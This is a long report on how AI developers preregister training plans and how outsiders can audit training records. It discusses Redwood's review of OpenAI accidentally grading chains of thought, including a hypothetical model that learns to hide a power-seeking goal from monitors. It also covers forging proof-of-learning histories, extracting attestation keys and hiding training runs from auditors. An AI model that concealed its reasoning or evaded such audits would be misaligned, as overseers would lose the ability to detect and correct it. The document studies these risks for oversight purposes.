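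The researchers wrote down the design, the measurements, the analysis and three predictions before sampling any training data, and all three predictions held. Each group had only one seed, so some of the differences could still be due to chance. The plan also required the experiment to stop if any benchmark reaction turned up in the sampled training pairs. The paper records one deviation from the plan, which concerns this rule and which readers would not otherwise have known about.

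Workshops at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 tried to make pre-registration a way of publishing. Researchers submitted a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and ran the experiments only after reviewers had judged the plan. A team could therefore publish even if its idea failed. The format suits experiments that take a few weeks on a few GPUs, and it has remained rare in machine learning.

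### Marin's issues

Among language model developers, Marin comes closest to routinely preregistering its work. It records every experiment as an issue, a numbered discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub. A researcher opens the issue with a hypothesis and a configuration before the run, and the results are later added to the same page.

Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of these issues to their charts and a one-line conclusion, even when the results were disappointing. Three trials added reformatted text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange to a cooldown, and the conclusion listed for each is "No major improvement compared to control." People curate the index by hand, and it leaves out experiments that never produced a run or a report, so a reader looking for plans that Marin abandoned early would have to search the issues directly.

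A GitHub issue is a weaker record than a trial registration because its writer can edit it. GitHub normally shows the earlier versions, but people with enough access can delete them.

### A registered loss of 2.252

For its large runs, Marin also registers a numerical prediction. In spring 2026, it launched a model with 129 billion parameters and predicted its final loss in advance. The model is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many parts of which only a few process any given token, so only 16 billion parameters are active at a time. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, by Marin co-founder Percy Liang (2026), gives the registered loss as 2.252 and the total computation as $10^{23}$ operations.

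Marin makes such forecasts with a scaling law fitted to a "ladder" of smaller runs, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4. For a later run, the formula was

$$L=1.5+AC^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is computing power, 1.5 is the assumed floor of the loss $L$, and the fit determines $A$ and $\alpha$. If the formula is right, a plot of $\log(L-1.5)$ against $\log C$ is a straight line, and the forecast is the point on the line at the large run's budget.

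Marin had evidence that small training runs could predict the results of much larger ones. Its *About Delphi* describes a series of conventional models, the largest of which has 25 billion parameters. A forecast based on smaller Delphi models, trained with 300 times less computing power, came within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss. Forecasting a benchmark score takes two steps. The developers first predict a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They then convert it into accuracy using a second curve, which is also fitted to other developers' models. The first step is needed because small models' accuracy stays near chance even while those probabilities improve.

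The 129-billion-parameter run ended within 1% of its registered loss (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*), which puts the final loss between about 2.229 and 2.275. Backlist, a site that reposted Liang's announcement, wrote that the run beat the forecast, which would put the loss below 2.252.

The 1% error makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. If the floor of 1.5 also applies to this run, only the remaining 0.752 of the predicted loss could vary, and the error of 0.0225 is 3% of that. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, to take an illustrative value, a run with a loss this far above its forecast would only match the forecast for a run with a quarter less computing power. The forecast was still good, especially for an architecture Marin had not used at that scale.

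The run also seems to have gone to plan. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that the run had no loss spikes, unlike Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model. Dial's chart of the run's loss marks no changes, while the chart beside it, for another model, Snowball, marks a shift in the data mixture and an extension of the context from 8,000 tokens to 65,000. This is more than most developers publish, though an unmarked chart is weaker evidence than a statement that nobody changed anything.

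### A forecast for a model that will change

For its next registration, Marin predicted how a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters would perform on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on text from many sources. The project made the prediction before it started training the model on 18 trillion tokens in August 2026. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, the nonprofit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, calls the prediction a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the training recipe during the run.

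This makes a success hard to interpret. If the loss turned out lower than predicted, the improvements might have helped, or the scaling law might have been too pessimistic. A miss would be more informative, because the model would have done worse than predicted despite the improvements. To test the law itself, Marin would have had to freeze the recipe, but it had good reasons not to, since the hardware was available and it had a deadline in December.

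Hall says the team documented the architecture and data on GitHub along with the predicted loss, whereas OpenAI registered only expected results for GPT-4. Training finished on November 5, nearly four weeks early. Dial marks several changes on the run's loss curve, including a new method for sending tokens between chips, a "data mix update", a second phase of the data mixture, and two extensions of the context, to 16,000 and then 65,000 tokens. The names suggest that the second phase was planned and the update wasn't, and readers can check this by comparing the run with the registered plan.

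They also need a measurement that stays the same when the data changes. Dial warns that Snowball's training loss isn't directly comparable with that of the 129-billion-parameter model, because Snowball trained on more code, which is easier to predict. Paloma avoids this problem because its text is fixed.

Because the run was public, other people could register forecasts too. *Meta Models* (2026) reports a forecast of the rest of the loss curve that was frozen on August 25, about five hours before the next evaluation. Its average error over the 14 evaluations scored was 0.0216, against 0.0576 for Marin's own law. But the forecast used five evaluations from the large run itself, while Marin's law used only the smaller runs. When the program that made it was restricted to the smaller runs, the error rose to 0.0788, so the advantage most likely came from those five evaluations.

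A registered prediction is easy to meet if its interval is wide. One forecast was for a loss of 2.031 at the end of training, with a 90% interval from 1.850 to 2.455. The loss was already 2.2525 when training was 15% complete, so the forecast would have counted as correct even if the loss had stayed there.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026), a study of software that makes routine decisions for AI agents, states that its "pre-registration" means a timestamp in version control, not an entry in an independent registry. As with a log, the writer's own computer supplies that date, so the researchers rely instead on GitHub's records of when they uploaded each plan.

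### Timestamped amendments

A team can amend a registered plan as long as it keeps the old version and records when and why it made the change.

*Pre-registration* (2026), a blog post from a small project, shows how little time it can take to revise a plan before a run. On August 9, the project's owner approved a plan for a short run at 19:59:04, then asked within about a minute for the largest batch that would fit and perhaps 40,000 steps. That version was estimated to take two and a half to three days on one GPU. At 20:08:53, the owner went back to the original plan of 10,000 steps, which would finish overnight. According to the last amendment, no training step had yet run. The amendment also changed the primary comparison to one with an earlier run of the same length and batch size.

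COMPare looked for switched primary outcomes, but the switch did no harm here because there were no results to influence the choice. If the owner had made the same amendment at step 9,000, a reader would have been right to discount it. Readers can tell the two cases apart by the timestamp and the number of steps completed.

Researchers sometimes can't carry out a plan as written. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) includes a table of forecasts, with odds, that researchers made before each run. In one, they gave a 60% chance that a model trained on problems with up to 16 variables would be at least 99% accurate on problems with 500. They could not build the task as registered, so they trained on up to 32 variables instead, and the model scored 100%. They report this result but leave the original forecast unscored. The table also marks forecasts added after a run had started, and it counts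 any forecast that didn't come true as a miss, however low its odds.

### Approving the changes in advance

Another approach is to register the changes themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve or clear many medical devices before sale, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new application. That is awkward for software that a manufacturer retrains often. In December 2022, Congress authorized predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes planned changes when it first applies. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

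The FDA's December 2024 guidance for devices that use AI recommends three parts. The right-hand column shows how a language-model developer might fill in each part for an invented change.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Invented example for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail for someone to test it | After step 200,000, code may rise from 20% of the data mixture to at most 30% |
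| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing the update, with the results it must achieve | Remove known test questions, train a copy for 2,000 steps, and adopt the change only if loss on fixed web text rises by less than 0.01 |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks | Better code, possibly worse results in smaller languages, and an unknown interaction with the planned longer context |

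The requirement to consider changes together would have been useful to OpenAI before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. An assessment on paper might not have predicted the problem, but it would have called for testing the combined changes for the risks of each one.

A plan of this kind can cover only changes that somebody foresees. It would suit Marin's longer context windows well, but a sudden change like its move to QK-Norm would need an amendment. Most language models also have no regulator equivalent to the FDA, so a plan would bind its developer only as far as someone else could check it and object.

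The same logic applies on a smaller scale. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at Argonne National Laboratory for users of its supercomputers. A second system reads the conversations and diagnoses why an answer failed, for example because the documentation lacked the information or because the search missed it. The researchers improve this system by editing its rules and prompts, which they call its harness. They adopt an edit only if the target cases improve and the control cases remain stable, and they also record rejected edits.

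The process includes control cases because an edit that fixes one kind of diagnosis can make another worse. It also includes "null edits", presumably to show how much results move when nothing important has changed, since small changes to a prompt can produce gains that later disappear. Agreement with a fixed set of expert judgments rose from 108 to 123 of 150 conversations. A rule like this is strongest if the team names the target and control cases before running the test, because otherwise it could label whatever improved as a target.

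### Safety cases before a run continues

Registered forecasts and change plans mostly cover performance. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving its agents, OpenAI proposed making safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways.

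A developer might argue that a training run is safe because the agents can't reach the internet, monitors would notice an attempt, and staff could stop the run in time. Each claim needs evidence, such as the results of a deliberate attempt to break out. Like registered outcomes, these claims are more useful if the developer makes them before the run, because it is easy to find reasons why a finished run was safe.

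A safety case also goes out of date when the run changes. New tools in an RL environment could give the agents a route to the internet, and a new reward could teach them to avoid the monitors. The safety case therefore has to list the assumptions it depends on, so that a change to any of them prompts a review. A program could stop training when an entry in the change log affects one of these assumptions, and wait for a person to review the case.

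### Registering a secret plan

A company that won't publish its data mixture can still prove later that it had a particular plan on a particular date. It writes the plan, adds a long random string $r$, and publishes only the hash

$$c=H(\text{plan},\,r).$$

The company publishes the plan and the string after the model's release, or whenever the secret has lost its value. Anyone can then calculate the hash and compare it with $c$. As in a hash chain, the company could not practically find a different plan that matches $c$.

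The random string prevents guessing. Suppose the plan consists only of the shares of four data sources, in whole percentages. There are

$$\binom{103}{3}=176{,}851$$

ways to divide 100 points among them, and a competitor could hash every one on a laptop almost instantly. With a random string of 256 bits, the competitor would have to guess the string as well, which is impossible in practice.

The company can publish a separate hash for each part of the plan. It could then reveal the evaluation plan at release and keep the data mixture secret for two more years. As with a log's hashes, it should publish these somewhere it doesn't control. *Bellman Language Models* used a version of this method, in which some uploads to a public repository contain only the hashes of frozen files.

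Sealing has a loophole. A company could register eleven forecasts for the same run, predicting losses of 2.20, 2.21 and so on up to 2.30, and open only the closest. If the final loss fell anywhere in that range, the opened forecast would look accurate to within 0.005, and its hash and date would both be genuine.

### Is registration worth the trouble?

Selective opening is one way a team can register many plans and mention only those that worked. The remedy is to number the registrations, tie each to a named run, and report on all of them. *Bellman Language Models* comes close to this. Its appendix lists every registration with its outcome, including missed targets and wrong forecasts. It also accounts for the test questions used on an earlier controller that the main text leaves out.

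The list also shows that retesting on new tasks uses up the reserve. The researchers held 495 telecom tasks in reserve and drew a new set of 114 for each test. The first two draws took all the tasks about lost service and mobile data, so the later sets contained only problems with picture messages. A new set keeps a team from tuning its system to old questions, but the new score may measure something narrower. Seven of the registrations are in the public repository. The researchers recorded the others only on their own machines, so readers have to trust that the list of those is complete.

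Engineers may object that training is exploratory and that nobody knows the right plan at the start. In its 8-billion-parameter run, for example, Marin valued a learning-rate schedule that it could use "without needing to pre-register cooldowns". With a fixed plan, the team would have learned much less.

Teams that register predictions can still explore. Registration separates results that test a prediction from results that suggest one, and a team can explore on small models first. Before the 535-billion-parameter run, Marin's engineers tried a new optimizer on the layer that turns tokens into numbers. It looked fine at the chosen learning rate. At 1.2 times that rate, the largest jump in the gradient went from about 6 times the typical size to about 60, so the team stopped using the new optimizer on that layer before registering anything. For an exploratory run, a developer can register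 that there is no forecast.

Preparing a forecast also delays the run. Hall lists the scaling runs needed for the forecast among the jobs the team had to finish before launch, and Dial recalls asking every week whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by December than starting at once. Most of that work would have been sensible anyway, since it also showed that the design was stable. Writing down the plan takes much less time. The August amendments took ten minutes.

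Registering a forecast can also make a developer more cautious. Dial writes that a registered forecast only means something if the architecture scales predictably, and a design very different from the two previous runs would have needed a larger advantage to justify the risk. Marin had other reasons to be careful, including its deadline. Still, a laboratory that expects the public to judge it by its forecasts may pass over a better design because its loss is harder to predict.

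The objection companies are most likely to act on is that registering plans would help their competitors. When OpenAI published measurements from its own pretraining, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Competitors would learn more from a plan for the next run than from those results. Sealing the plans would answer most of this objection, but the public would have to wait to read them. An outside body that received the plans in confidence could count them and hold the company to opening each one on a set date.

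## Can an outsider check that the record is true and complete?

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let some graders read models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which may teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. Anthropic had already disclosed similar errors. OpenAI found its errors by building a system to detect such cases and running it on past training. It concluded that the affected models' reasoning was probably about as revealing as before, and it shared a draft of its account with outsiders. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is their response, based on the draft and on conversations with OpenAI's staff.

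### What Redwood could conclude from OpenAI's account

As evidence, OpenAI compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much a model's reasoning reveals about its behaviour. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

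Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence rules out a large effect, and the reviewer writes that it removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added. The remaining concern is about effects too small for these tests to detect. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with "blind" graders, which didn't see it, about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. Two blind graders could plausibly disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

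To show why such a small effect might matter, Redwood describes an imaginary case. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marks it down each time. Over a long enough run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without giving it up, and the monitorability score might not move. OpenAI had used the affected grader in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's episodes, so the share of all episodes with this penalty would be

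$$0.015\times0.001=1.5\times10^{-5}.$$

The review gives $1.5\times10^{-4}$, which is ten times too high. That figure would be correct for 1% of the affected episodes, a share Redwood uses elsewhere in the review. The error exaggerates the hypothetical case, but the general concern still holds because OpenAI's comparison doesn't rule out an effect on 1% of scores either.

Whether such a rare penalty could change a model depends on how many episodes there were. OpenAI withheld the scale of its reinforcement learning as commercially sensitive, and Redwood calls this the most important fact missing from the account. In a footnote, Redwood supposes a run of ten trillion tokens, in which the penalty would affect up to 1.5 billion tokens at 1%, or 150 million at 0.1%. Redwood thinks the larger amount could plausibly be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment on the subject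 has used.

OpenAI had tried to fill this gap with experiments. It trained models with graders that saw the reasoning, and the properties it measured did not change much. In all but one case, the training included more affected samples than that of any released model. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But rare admissions of a bad goal might disappear at a different rate, and OpenAI hadn't tested for that.

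Redwood's verdict on OpenAI's account depends on how a reader treats missing information. If the reader assumes that the unknown facts favour OpenAI, the account is very reasonable. If the reader ignores every claim made without evidence, it is somewhat weaker, because OpenAI's staff say in several places that something is fine without showing why. If the reader suspects that OpenAI chose its evidence to persuade, the account is "absolutely not convincing". Redwood came closest to the second approach. An auditor whose job is to spare the public from having to trust the company would need to meet the third standard, and could not have done so just by reading OpenAI's account carefully.

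The review improved the disclosure because OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood also invited other companies to send it similar documents, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. Still, Redwood was frank in the review about what OpenAI left out.

Redwood also points out that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of older ones, so a model could inherit uninformative reasoning from a predecessor even if nothing went wrong in its own training. An auditor would need the records of the earlier models too to rule this out.

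### How many episodes would an auditor have to read?

An auditor with access to the training episodes could look for faults directly. A random sample of 100 episodes would almost surely include one affected by a fault as common as Anthropic's, which affected 8% of episodes. The chance would have been 78% for OpenAI's fault, which affected 1.5%, and would be only about 1% for a fault that affects 0.01%.

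An auditor needs to read about $3/f$ episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a rare fault that affects a share $f$ of them. The penalty in Redwood's imaginary case affects 1.5 in 100,000 episodes, so the auditor would need to read about 200,000. But if the log records which grader scored each episode, the auditor can limit the sample to the affected 1.5%. The penalty occurs in 0.1% of those, so about 3,000 episodes are enough.

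Knowing when a fault was likely to do the most harm helps in the same way. In its earlier post on Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research suggests concentrating some audits on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. Suppose a fault affects 0.01% of all episodes, all in the last hundredth of the run. It then affects 1% of the episodes in that stretch, so a hundred samples from there have a 63% chance of revealing it, compared with 1% for a hundred samples from the whole run. The inspector also has to know what counts as a fault. Redwood expects an inspection to catch exposed reasoning only if someone has told the inspector that it should not be there.

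These calculations assume that the auditor samples from the complete set, but a developer could remove embarrassing episodes first. To guard against this, the developer can give the auditor a hash of the full collection before learning which episodes the auditor will choose. The auditor can also count the records. If each training step uses 8,192 answers, a run of 10,000 steps should leave 81.92 million records, and the developer has to explain any shortfall.

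### Rerunning part of the training

To confirm that the recorded data and settings produced the published weights, an auditor has to repeat some of the training, because a sample of episodes shows only what the graders received. Anyone with enough computing power can do this for a fully open model. Leon Bergen, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, told Ai2 that his team could change one component of the Olmo pipeline and measure the effect against the official checkpoints, so it "didn't have to guess" which component was responsible.

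For closed models, computer scientists have designed protocols in which a developer proves how it trained a model to a verifier. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed an early one in *Proof-of-Learning*, mainly to settle disputes over who had trained a model and who had stolen it. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals along with the order of the data, hashes of the data and the settings. The verifier later loads a checkpoint $W_t$, repeats the next $k$ steps, and compares the result, $W'_{t+k}$, with the developer's own checkpoint, $W_{t+k}$. It accepts the segment if

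$$\lVert W'_{t+k}-W_{t+k}\rVert<\delta.$$

The tolerance $\delta$ is necessary because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different chips. The researchers tested the protocol on small image classifiers and argued that faking a history would take at least as much work as real training.

Other researchers soon disproved this. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) made tiny changes to training images so that a training step on them led from one invented checkpoint to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who included several of the protocol's inventors, found forgeries that took less computation. For example, the verifier saved time by rerunning only the largest updates, so a forger could compute a few large updates honestly and invent the rest. A forger could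 also make each update so small that the result stayed within $\delta$ regardless of the data. The group concluded that nobody could build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

These forgers started with only a finished model. A developer who wants to hide one change in the middle of a real run has an easier task, because almost all of the history is genuine.

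In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) adapted the idea to questions about data. In outline, a "proof of training data" works as follows.

1. The developer commits to the dataset, code and settings by handing over their hashes. A random seed that the developer can't choose freely then fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and commits to each one with a hash.
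3. After training, the developer gives the verifier the records, and the verifier picks some of the segments between neighbouring checkpoints.
4. The verifier reruns those segments on the recorded data and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The verifier checks the segments it doesn't rerun with a test that takes less computation. A language model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. If a segment did contain the web pages that the developer says it did, the checkpoint at its end should predict those pages better than the checkpoint at its start, and the improvement should be larger than on similar pages that the model has never seen. The researchers report that their methods caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning. Their main experiments used GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

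The test that takes less computation is good at catching a developer who lists data the model never saw, but worse at catching one who leaves a little data off the list. Small omissions matter. Bordt and Pawelczyk raised a model's accuracy on school mathematics by replacing 0.09% of its data. Rerunning the segment where the omitted data was used would expose the omission, but the verifier has to pick that segment. If a developer falsified one segment out of 50, the verifier's chance of picking it equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats.

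Marin's 8-billion-parameter model gives an idea of the cost. Marin kept a permanent checkpoint about every 250 billion tokens, which is roughly a fiftieth of the run. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, rerunning one such segment takes

$$6\times(8\times10^{9})\times(2.5\times10^{11})=1.2\times10^{22}$$

operations. On a thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, this would take a little over eight hours. Checkpoints ten times as frequent would cut the time to 50 minutes but take up ten times the storage.

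Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat than pretraining because the model generates its own training material, partly at random, and may use websites or tools that have changed by the time of the audit. If the developer kept every output and reward, a verifier could repeat the updates to the weights but would have to trust the developer's record of the old web pages.

### Making reruns match exactly

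The tolerance that forgers exploited in proof-of-learning exists because computers round numbers. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it still ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Different types of graphics chip add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the tiny differences that result grow over thousands of training steps.

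In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) describe a way to remove the small differences between results from different chips. The developer calculates at higher precision than it needs and rounds after each intermediate operation, so that two chips with slightly different results usually round to the same number. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that the chips might disagree, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

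When a rerun can reproduce the weights exactly, the two sides can compare hashes without allowing for small differences. If the final hashes differ, they compare hashes from the middle of the run to see whether the disagreement began before or after that point, then keep halving the interval until they find the first step where they disagree. For a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only that step.

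The method is "optimistic" in that people accept a training record unless an auditor challenges it. To know whether to challenge it, the auditor first has to repeat the training, which for the largest models would cost as much as the original run. The storage and extra precision add to that cost. *Verde* (2025), from the company Gensyn, instead uses software that fixes the order of the arithmetic on every chip, so the developer doesn't have to record its rounding decisions. The tests with GPT-2 are still far from full scale, as Marin's 535-billion-parameter model is more than 4,500 times as large.

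### Proofs that keep the data secret

In a rerun, the verifier sees the data and the weights, which companies guard closely. A developer could also train on an evaluator's private test questions if it saw them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need protection too, and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it.

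A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement might be that applying a given learning rule to data and starting weights with specified hashes produces new weights with a specified hash. The developer turns every operation in the calculation into an equation and proves that all the equations hold, without revealing the numbers. The verifier doesn't need to trust the developer's machines or repeat the calculation.

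Producing such a proof takes the developer an enormous amount of extra computation. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. The verifier can check the proof in a fraction of a second, however long the training lasted. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model took 192,000 steps. At 15 minutes per step, the proofs would take 2,000 days, even if the model were no larger than the classifier. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) reported less than a second per step for a network of about the same size as the classifier, but the times are not directly comparable because the two kinds of proof differ. Both networks are thousands of times smaller than Marin's.

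Secure hardware is much faster. Some processors, including recent Nvidia AI chips, can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator can't read. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it loaded. In principle, an auditor could receive an attestation that approved training code read data with a certain hash and wrote a certain checkpoint.

The auditor then has to trust the chip, and the company under audit may own the building where the chip sits. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that a home-made device costing less than $1,000, attached to the memory of current servers, could extract secret keys, in some cases including those that sign attestations. An attacker could use the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's protection as well. A laboratory that rents its machines from a cloud company has less opportunity to attach such a device than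 one that owns them.

### Hidden runs and missing reasons

None of these proofs would reveal a run that the developer never mentioned. Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. A company that did the same could prove the full training history of its winning variant without disclosing the other 26.

To find hidden training runs, an auditor has to account for how the developer's chips were used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would pick chips at random and ask the owner to show which declared run each hash came from. This would require changes to the chips' built-in software and a register of who owns them, so one company could not set it up alone.

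A simpler check is to compare all the computation a cluster performed with the computation recorded in the training log. Marin's final 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 6.4 trillion tokens, but the project processed about 7.5 trillion. An auditor who saw both figures would know to ask about the other 1.1 trillion or so. The comparison would miss small experiments, which can be hard to distinguish from ordinary maintenance and testing.

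The proofs also leave out the reasons for a change. An exact rerun can show that a developer changed the reward at step 18,400, but not whether the change was an honest correction or an attempt to raise a benchmark score. The hash of a file called "synthetic mathematics" doesn't show whether somebody wrote the problems by rephrasing test questions. To find out, an auditor has to read the file and talk to the people who made it.

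### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had already examined companies' private evidence before anyone promised it an office. It lists reviews of Anthropic's risk reports among its publications. A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and their chains of thought for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies had approval over which non-public evidence it published.

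The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how little time outsiders may get. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another organization were initially allowed two days at OpenAI and eventually had six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

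This weakens the sampling calculation too. If an AI reader detects only half of the faulty episodes, and misses the rest at random, it needs to read twice as many for the same chance of finding a fault. If it consistently misses one kind of fault, reading more episodes won't help it find that kind.

Apollo Research, which tests models for covert attempts to subvert their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders used to test mostly the final checkpoint shortly before release, although a model may do harm inside the company long before then. It proposes "training-run assessments", in which a third party examines intermediate checkpoints, RL environments, reward signals, fine-tuning data and the developer's response to warning signs. Such an assessment would cover most of what belongs in a change log.

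In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic made its first such arrangement with a nonprofit in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

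OpenAI followed on November 16 with narrower agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

| Evaluator | Access to training records | Main limits |
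|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Code, datasets, checkpoints, reinforcement-learning results with rewards, records of interventions | Agreed claims, models and periods, and approved employees |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of checkpoints, training and evaluation outputs, and monitoring records | One large reinforcement-learning run at first |
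| Transluce at OpenAI | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety-case documents | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems, to monitor and debug training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's access to OpenAI's models comes closest to an outside check on a change log. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. One of the team's four questions is whether training gave models an incentive to subvert control. The team can query intermediate checkpoints and see rewards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an intervention record listed a reward correction at a certain step, Apollo could test checkpoints from before and after it to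 see whether behaviour changed. Apollo could not establish that the records were complete, because they would not include corrections to models or during periods that the agreement does not cover.

Evaluators will also find it hard to check the stated reason for a change. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's four assessors can read its internal Slack, where employees message one another. Messages from the day of a change would be some of the best evidence of why somebody made it. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,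 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Such a check of a training log would mean comparing the changes OpenAI made with those its rules allowed.

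### Who decides what the public learns?

An evaluator who discovers that a record is false may be unable to publish the proof. Companies worry that reports will reveal trade secrets, and the details of a data mixture or a reward may be both a trade secret and the evidence for a risk. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this account.

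Later agreements are looser. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted content. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case.

Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that. A formal attestation is useful to an auditor because the company has to commit to a specific statement about its training, which it rarely does in a system card.

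Evaluators' pay and business ties also differ. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only computing and workspace. Anthropic pays for the work of its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter.

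GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessors who visit for a few weeks can find faults already in the records, but developers keep changing rewards and environments after the assessors leave. A company can also decline to invite them back, unless the law requires an audit.

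## What does the law require developers to document and disclose?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, requires developers to log the changes they make during training. Developers have to describe the model they release and update the description after some later changes. As a result, a developer may have to keep a dated record of a new reward introduced after release, but not of one introduced two weeks before. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but other laws rely mostly on documents that developers write about their own models.

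### The EU's file for regulators

*Article 53* of the AI Act, which the European Commission has published online, requires the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it, to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, and Annex XI to the Act lists its minimum contents. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can ask to see the documentation, but the public can't.

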